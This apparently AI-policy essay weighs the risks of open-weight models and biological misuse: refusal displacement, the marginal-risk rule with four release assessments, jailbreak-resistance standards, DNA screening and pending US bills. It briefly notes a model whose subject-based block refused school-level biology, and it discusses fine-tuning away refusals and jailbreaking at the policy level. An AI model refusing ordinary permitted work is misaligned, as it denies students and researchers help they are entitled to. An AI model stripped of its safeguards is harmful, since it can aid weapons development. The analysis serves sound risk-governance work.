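The coal gas case is a poor guide to people with a long-term plan. A suicidal crisis often passes within hours or days, so even a small obstacle can outlast it, whereas a weapons project takes months or years, which gives its organisers time to find another model. The alternatives available to suicidal people also did not improve every few months, as open-weight models do. Natural gas worked just as well for cooking, so ordinary households had no reason to look for a way around the change. Refusals do inconvenience ordinary users, and the workarounds that frustrated scientists pay for or build then become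 available to others, as the chikungunya platform shows. Researchers could also measure the effect of the gas change because thousands of people died by suicide every year, but biological attacks are so rare that researchers could not detect a 35% fall.

Research on crime prevention suggests that displacement is only partial. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not target. Displacement may be more common with chatbots, because trying another one takes a minute, while burglars tend to work in areas they know and face some risk on an unfamiliar street.

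The closest comparison may be with online communities that lose their platform. In a 2021 paper, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two groups that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. They found that both groups became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one, the people who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. Refusals may affect would-be attackers in a similar way, discouraging most of the curious and leaving a smaller, more committed group on models that no company monitors.

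## Should a model be released because similar ones already exist?

Every open-weight release gives people another model to try when others refuse them, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Developers often respond that anyone can already download an equally good model. This argument applies the marginal-risk rule, which judges a release by the risk it adds to what already exists.

### How the rule spread

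The best-known form of the rule comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. An assessor first describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

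Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2. In their own analysis, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people. They warned that their framework cannot settle release decisions by itself, because it does not weigh added risk against benefits and leaves out unforeseen dangers.

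In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the idea, assessing open-weight models by the risks they add to existing technologies, including closed models. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* adds that NTIA wanted officials to track how far open models lag behind closed ones and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right test for openness.

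AI companies have written related ideas into their safety policies. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. These clauses go further than the original rule because they can weaken the protection on a closed model that its developer could still control.

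The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists other models' capabilities among the things a company may study when it analyses a risk. But each company that signs must also set and justify criteria for what risk is acceptable.

A signatory to the EU Code of Practice can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. For example, it may not have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains a model in three sizes. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller two in the same way, it has little extra to do for them. The signatory is therefore comparing its model with one that somebody has shown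 to be safe, whereas the marginal-risk rule allows a comparison with any existing model, however dangerous.

### Four releases

Four developers have published assessments that show how the rule works in practice.

| Model | Main comparison for weapons risks | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and the closed model o3 | A small amount of new biological capability |
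| Code World Model (report dated May 2026) | Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b | No additional catastrophic risk |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | A web search | Nothing beyond what is on the web |
| Beam (November 2026) | 12 other open-weight models, with a human trial against Kimi K3 | No material change |

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss is the most thorough. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and to become as good at biology as they could make it. They assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The altered model refused almost nothing. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. It did about as well as the other open-weight models or slightly better,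 with a clear lead on one troubleshooting test.

This method measures what an attacker could turn the model into, which matters more for an open-weight release than how the model behaves when first released. OpenAI also compared the model with o3, which tied the decision to a danger level and not only to what rivals had published. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the scores suggest.

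The comparison with o3 is a more questionable measure of added risk. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. But people who jailbreak o3 can lose their accounts, a risk that people running gpt-oss privately don't face. An open-weight model could therefore match o3's scores and still be much more useful to an attacker.

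Code World Model is a fairly small programming model with 32 billion parameters. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it scored 31.2% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, about the same as the expert benchmark of 31% and well below gpt-oss at 48.1%. Meta's conclusion is plausible for such a weak model. Meta did not test a maliciously fine-tuned version because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That reason is less convincing, because one expert can publish an altered version for everyone else, as people have done in thousands of repositories. Meta intends to explore such tests in future.

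The Swiss team behind Apertus used a stricter baseline, a shallow web search, which does not become more helpful whenever another company publishes a model. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) asked whether their model would help someone build a chemical or other weapon at home more than such a search would. They left out biological and nuclear weapons, reasoning that these need equipment or materials that such a person would struggle to get.

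For several other dangers, however, the Swiss team compared Apertus with existing open-weight models. Apertus usually corrected harmful health advice but failed to do so in Serbian, the least widely used of the five languages tested. The team released the model anyway because it still did better than other commonly used open-weight models. That may have been sensible for a public research model, but it shows how developers can come to accept a known fault because other models have worse ones.

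Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* bases the rating partly on a small planning trial, in which people using Beam scored lower on average than people using Kimi K3.

Without an internet-only group, such a trial can only rank the two models. If the groups had averaged 60 and 65 points, Beam would still have ranked as less helpful, and the ranking would not have revealed that both models might be dangerous. In this trial, most participants scored zero, which is somewhat reassuring. Assuming that nobody can score below zero, an internet-only group would have averaged at least zero, so Beam's average benefit in this sample was at most its group's average score of 0.4 points. But the trial cannot show whether the one person who did well with Kimi K3 would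 have done nearly as well with a search engine. Beam's low average may also partly reflect refusals, which someone could remove after the release.

### The case for publishing

The argument for the rule is strongest when everyone who wants dangerous help can get equally good help from an existing model, with no more effort or risk. Withholding another model then prevents no attacks, but hospitals and companies lose a model they could run on their own machines, and researchers lose one whose inner workings they could study. Apertus is especially valuable to researchers because its developers also published the training data, which most open-weight companies keep private.

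A new model can reduce risk. Beam refuses far more of the dangerous requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test than most open-weight models do, so casual users would be a smaller risk if they chose it over a more permissive model. But a determined attacker would choose the permissive model or an altered version of Beam. Withholding such a model also leaves the market to developers who take less care.

But most releases add something, and models with similar test scores can differ in who is able to use them. Stored at four bits per parameter, Beam's weights take about 250 gigabytes and fit in the memory of two H200 chips, while Kimi K3 needs 12. Beam scored slightly higher on the pathogen test, so it offers at least that knowledge to people who could not afford to run Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that Beam does not make harmful activity more accessible than a comparable open model would. Reflection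 also advertises how little computing power Beam needs. Both statements could be true if hardware never held attackers back, but the knowledge tests do not show that.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection is that each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models come out in turn and each raises the existing risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

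An assessment might not detect a 5% improvement. Meta's score for gpt-oss on the pathogen test has a margin of error of 8.8 percentage points, and a 5% improvement on that score would be only 2.4 points. A developer that looks for a clear difference from existing models will usually find none, even if the models are steadily improving.

The baseline changed across the four assessments. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it was not far ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. By the time of Meta's report, gpt-oss was one of the models against which Code World Model looked unremarkable, and it was later one of Beam's 12 comparison models. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored 39.4% on the pathogen test in Meta's report. Beam scored 61% on a later version of the test in November 2026, but was only 0.3 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to test scores, so these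 figures show only that the baseline changed a great deal in 19 months.

Supporters of the rule can answer that the baseline rises because earlier models really are available. Blocking the tenth model would not undo the release of the first nine, so its developer is right to ask only what the tenth adds. This is a good answer for a single developer with no influence over the others, but a much weaker one for a company that releases a new model every few months, because its own earlier releases are part of the baseline.

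The answer also fails when several developers use each other's plans to justify their own. Two companies might each train a model more dangerous than anything public. Each expects the other to publish and reasons that its own release will make no difference. Both publish, as each predicted, but together they have made such models public when neither had to. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome by himself, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

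Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers' results are comparable only if they use the same baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer that chooses its own comparison models can pick ones that make its release look harmless.

### What crossing a dangerous level might cost

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in 2025 that there would be about 100,000 expected deaths a year if models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons became available with open weights. He compared this with a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards, so his baseline does not rise as developers release more models.

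"Expected" deaths are an average over possible futures, and most years would have none. The estimate comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt assumed had killed about 30 million people. He thought open-weight models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, and an increase of about 0.33 points would give 100,000.

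Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain, especially because nobody knows how many people are both willing to attempt such an attack and at least slightly competent. Publicity about one attempt might inspire others. Experience will not resolve the uncertainty soon, because even if the extra risk were 0.33 percentage points a year, there would be about a 97% chance that it caused no pandemic in ten years.

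Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed this harm. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study and alter capable models, which may help them learn to control more powerful future systems. They may also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than the releases would take. Without that reduction, he thought, releasing the models would probably do more harm than good.

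Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on a second estimate that is at least as uncertain as the first. One critic replied that safety researchers mostly worked with small open-weight models and had hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their most dangerous models. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He did not campaign for open-weight releases, and he thought they would probably become harmful overall once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

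The deaths in this estimate result from crossing a level of capability, and many small releases can together cross it. If each developer counts only the capability its own release adds, none has to account for the 100,000 deaths. It is unclear whether open-weight models have already crossed that level. They outscore experts on written virology tests, but in the Active Site trial, closed models from 2025 did little to improve beginners' success in the laboratory.

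### Ways to stop the drift

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at web search without any language model, or at the open-weight models available on a particular date. If regulators allowed a total increase of 25% above that baseline, the fourth release in the ten-model example would pass at 22% and the fifth would fail at 28%. This limit would stop small increases from adding up indefinitely, but if someone published the fifth model anyway, perhaps in another country, blocking a sixth that is no more capable would not protect anyone. Later developers would also face restrictions because of risks that others had created.

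An absolute threshold bars open-weight models from having a given capability, whatever rivals have done, so there is no need to choose a baseline. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. In their framework, marginal risk determines how much testing a release needs, and models that exceed the best closed ones need the most. But the developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", and should set the limits lower for open weights than for closed models.

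This combination is better than either rule alone. It lets developers publish useful models below the threshold without proving that they are harmless, but doesn't let them excuse a dangerous release above it by pointing to another one. However, it is hard to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who warned the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A threshold also achieves less if some developers ignore it, though it can still delay the first release above it, which does most of the damage.

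A developer that is unsure whether to release a model can release it in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a service Z.AI controlled, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives testers time to find problems while the company can still act on them, but it offers no protection once the weights are published.

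Under cumulative accounting, developers would report how much each release increases risk over the best existing models and how much risk has increased in total since a fixed date. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of this kind because small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. A company can calculate the total but can do little about the part its competitors caused, so a public body would have to track the total and decide when it is too high. NTIA's plan to monitor the lag between open and closed models would have supplied some of the data, but Zhang finds that governments still have no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restrictions.

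Better trials would make either figure more credible. Reflection, which had 20 participants, could have added ten more who used only a search engine. If developers used the same task and kind of internet-only group for every major release, they could see how far the total had risen, even when each new model was only slightly better than the last.

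## What does each route imply for restriction policy?

A public body that tracked the total risk would still have to choose which restrictions to require, and that choice depends largely on where else people can get the information when a model refuses them. Nobody can make a fact secret once it is in textbooks. The operator of a closed model can fix a jailbreak after someone finds it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to act before releasing the weights.

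### Textbooks and the case for tiered access

Refusing to state textbook facts mostly burdens students and researchers. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the kind of help as well as the subject, and would be strictest about selecting, ordering and troubleshooting, which a library does not provide. Fable 5's original block was based almost entirely on subject, so it blocked school-level biology.

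A rule against providing plans is harder to enforce than a ban on a subject, because someone can ask for a plan one harmless-looking fact at a time. The operator therefore has to consider a whole conversation, or weeks of requests from one account. Anthropic's 30-day records make this possible, but nobody can review requests this way when a model runs on a private computer.

Legitimate scientists need tailored help too, so the rule also has to distinguish between users, as the tiers in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark do. Without trusted access, a developer has to choose between refusing vaccine researchers and helping anyone who claims to be one.

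The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly vet organisations. That suits a university or a drug company, but an independent researcher may have trouble qualifying. Enrolment for Anthropic's strongest models has also been slow. Some scientists already complain about blocked work, and the delay weakens the restriction if they lose patience and pay for more permissive alternatives.

Vetting can also let the wrong people in. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases got around its country bans, and a state programme can give its staff respectable affiliations. Operators therefore have to keep monitoring the accounts they approve. Sellers of synthetic DNA also have to check their customers, so a shared credential might save both industries some work. But one mistaken approval would then help someone get both the advice and the materials.

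### How much resistance to jailbreaks is enough?

A law that required perfect resistance to jailbreaks would forbid every leading model, since the AI Security Institute has jailbroken all those it tested. A workable standard would instead set a minimum amount of effort that a jailbreak must take. For example, a regulator could require that an outside team of experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours of work.

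The details of the test would matter more than the number. The regulator would have to specify the testers' skill, how good an answer must be to count, and whether the operator may ban the testers' accounts. Allowing bans makes the test more realistic, but the result then depends on the operator's vigilance as well as the safeguards, so a regulator would probably want results with and without bans. The required effort should be higher for models that offer help unavailable elsewhere, and should rise as testers improve.

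Closed models differed so widely in Cisco's tests that a standard would probably achieve more by improving the weakest than by perfecting the strongest. Companies with weak safeguards are also the least likely to adopt a standard voluntarily. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute has asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

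Outside testing before release will miss some jailbreaks, so operators also need to hear about those quickly. A method that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's, and a confidential reporting system would let both fix the fault before it becomes public. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, included a reporting channel open to developers and the public. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises that version for leaving out whistleblower protection. Without it, the employees who know most about a failure might lose their jobs for reporting it.

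### When should a jailbreak lead to withdrawal?

The government's removal of Fable 5 in June shows why it would help to decide in advance how to respond to a jailbreak. Short of withdrawing the model, an operator can ban the accounts involved, train a classifier to detect the method, or send all questions on a subject to a weaker model until the jailbreak is fixed. Withdrawal makes sense only if these steps are too slow or fail, and if the jailbreak gives people substantial help that they could not get elsewhere.

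Suppose 50 people with harmful projects use a universal jailbreak before the operator blocks it, and each has a 2% chance of success with the model's help. If a public open-weight model would have given them a 1.8% chance, the jailbreak adds 0.1 expected successes. If their best alternative would have given them only a 0.5% chance, it adds 0.75. These invented figures probably overstate the effect of a brief failure, because a project that takes months needs more than a week of access.

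The same jailbreak could therefore justify withdrawing the closed model one month but not the next, if a comparable open-weight model came out in between. This is uncomfortable because, like the marginal-risk rule, it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. But keeping the closed model offline would not remove the open-weight one, and would push more people towards a model that no company monitors. A public rule should at least require officials to tell the operator what they found. Anthropic says they did not do so in June.

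### The open-weight letter and Amodei's reply

Open weights became the most contentious part of the debate in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American ones through distillation. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, and Anthropic was not among them.

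Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but the signatories oppose prohibition. They argue that open weights strengthen competition, give customers control over their own data, and let universities and small companies build on advanced models. They ask the government to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and avoid premature restrictions.

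They also argue for open models on safety grounds. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for faults and give defenders of computer systems tools comparable to the attackers'.

This argument is convincing for much safety research, which would be impossible without weights to study and alter. It is also plausible for cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. But the letter never mentions biological weapons, and finding a biological weakness is much easier than protecting everyone against it. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a poor test for a release that nobody can reverse and that could, at worst, cause a pandemic.

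Dario Amodei also opposes a ban in his reply, which Anthropic published on July 27. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and writes that Anthropic never advocated banning open weights. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, wherever they come from. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

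Amodei proposes three other measures: stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wants the tests to settle whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions modular training as a promising method. His main worry is authoritarian governments having stronger models than the US, and his second is the misuse of open weights.

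He disagrees with the letter most clearly about defence. He fears that capable models may help attackers turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. His general point about biology is sound, although the first vaccines were ready in less than a year, faster than he implies. Making and distributing enough of them took much longer.

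Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also benefit Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. His criticism makes Amodei's call for mandatory testing less reassuring, though it does not refute Amodei's argument about biology.

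Despite their dispute, both sides reject a ban, favour rigorous testing, and want targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. Neither the letter nor the main text of Amodei's reply covers the harder question of what should happen when an open-weight model fails a mandatory test.

### Would restricting open models make people less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against restriction because people who lose access to open models may turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can supervise them. Gomes also argues that countries without large data centres would suffer most, because open weights are one of the few ways they can run advanced AI under their own control.

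The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures how many comply. We also can't infer much about people planning an attack from employees who want an easier working day, because attackers have more reason to persist and more to lose.

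The argument is strongest against restrictions that offer honest users nothing in return. Gomes expects that subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more people where auditing is possible, though some would still leave to avoid oversight. Gomes would rather keep weights widely available and build safeguards into the chips, which could verify what they run. That might work for new chips in large data centres, but it would do little about chips already in use or small models on home computers. It would also give whoever controls the verification great power over ordinary computing.

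### What governments can do about open weights

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiered release, in which developers release models more openly as they demonstrate more safety. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Casper and colleagues add that tests before release must cover modified versions of the model. They expect safeguards against tampering to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome at best, so developers should assume that some users will succeed at it.

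National testing rules do not bind developers abroad. Amodei writes that effective testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Chinese policy still favours open weights. The Wire China reports that on the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged a conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China also suggests that limits may now be necessary.

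Duties on hosting services would reach some people whom developers can't. A few providers account for most downloads of altered models, so enforcement would not have to reach everyone. But existing rules can miss the people who make such models. Gomes notes that EU guidelines place new duties only on those who modify a model significantly, while removing its safeguards takes very little computing. Hosts would also need better filters than the free ones LatchBio tested. None of this would affect someone who already has a copy and the hardware to run it.

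Limits on distillation and chips act earlier, by slowing development of the next open-weight model. The letter defends distillation as a widely used technique with legitimate purposes. Amodei argues that industrial-scale distillation brings Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a crackdown would lengthen that lag and make restrictions on closed models more valuable. The benefit may be smaller for biology, where the models being distilled already refuse many requests.

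Chip controls also slow developers without stopping them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model under export restrictions. A US ban on publishing dangerous weights would restrict American developers more directly, but it would not affect copies of Kimi K3 or future Chinese releases.

### Restriction as delay

If open-weight models follow closed ones within months, restrictions on closed models mostly delay attackers' access. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, an open-weight model matches it in six months, and the defence takes three years to build. Without a restriction, attackers could use the ability for 36 months before the defence is ready. A perfect restriction on the closed model would cut this by a sixth, to 30 months. If governments had started work early enough for the defence to be ready in six months, the same restriction would remove the whole period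 of exposure.

A delay has some value even if nobody uses it to build defences. If the danger from the best model available to attackers doubles every year, keeping attackers six months behind lowers the danger at any given moment by about 29% (1 − 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.29). This benefit disappears if the danger stops growing, because open-weight models then catch up for good.

In cybersecurity, a few months may be enough to find and fix many flaws before attackers have the same tools. Vaccines, hospital capacity and stockpiles of protective equipment take longer, so governments have to start before a dangerous model appears. OpenAI's policy framework includes such a plan, a government-wide strategy for resilience in computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The framework would also strengthen CAISI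 as the government's main evaluator of AI models and turn several state laws into a federal law that overrides the states.

### Controls on synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that manufacture it to a given sequence. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening applies equally whether the customer learned from a textbook, a jailbroken model or an open-weight model, so better AI advice does not make it redundant. But it does not cover chemical weapons or biological projects that need no synthetic DNA.

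The United States issued its first DNA screening policy with real penalties on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether screening works. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for it for up to five years.

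NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes a report in *Science* on experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, who ran the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2, also welcomes the policy but thinks a determined buyer could exploit its exemption for very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy leaves out benchtop machines already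 in use and other ways of altering DNA. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

Gronvall also objects that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Foreign suppliers have a stronger incentive to follow American rules if those rules cover all American buyers, which depends on Congress.

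Support for going further is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an obvious interest in placing duties on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) adds that former White House officials and national security experts also signed.

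Congress has not yet made screening compulsory for everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January 2026, and it went to committee. *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, a House bill from August, is also in committee, according to PolicySoup. A narrower bill on technical standards for screening passed from the House to the Senate in July, according to BillTrack50. NTI wants Congress to combine the two broader bills into one that covers every supplier, and to pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

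Partial coverage can still protect people if an attacker doesn't know where the gaps are. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost no risk. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through.

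Even a popular defence can take years to put in place. NTI says the White House issued the policy 15 months after its deadline, and it does not take full effect until October 2027, more than two years after that deadline. Recent estimates put open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind closed ones, so a restriction on closed models that began on the day of the deadline would have covered only a fraction of the time needed.

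### What US measures cover in December 2026

The federal government already influences releases without a licensing law. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as *Lawfare* explained in October 2026. Such access can affect a launch. For example, OpenAI said it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration approved the wider release in July.

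This access comes at the right time for an open-weight model, but it does not require the developer to wait for a favourable result, and a foreign developer need not take part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, so an auditor might examine a model before its release, but Moonshot is not among the companies Reuters named.

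Three bills would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Their comparison does not address open weights, so the table's last column is inferred from how each bill works.

| Bill | Who tests | Main power | Likely consequence for open weights |
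|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Useful if the regulator acts before publication |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release | The regulator could keep a dangerous model's weights unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Tests before deployment could prevent publication, but a later halting order could not recall copies |

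The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives some idea of how a regulator might judge a release. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it applies to models "made available or used" in commerce, which seems broad enough to include published weights. A test of this kind considers the model's total risk, so a developer could not pass it merely by pointing to a similar model.

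The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering weight security, incident response and deployment decisions. It also provides for rules on when a modified model counts as substantially new. Those rules might not cover cheap removal of safeguards, which the EU guidelines also leave out.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Act seems to be aimed more at models that act on their own than at people who deliberately misuse them, so it might not apply when someone gets weapons advice from an altered copy of a model.

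None of the three bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is more than twice the longest recent estimate of the open-weight lag.
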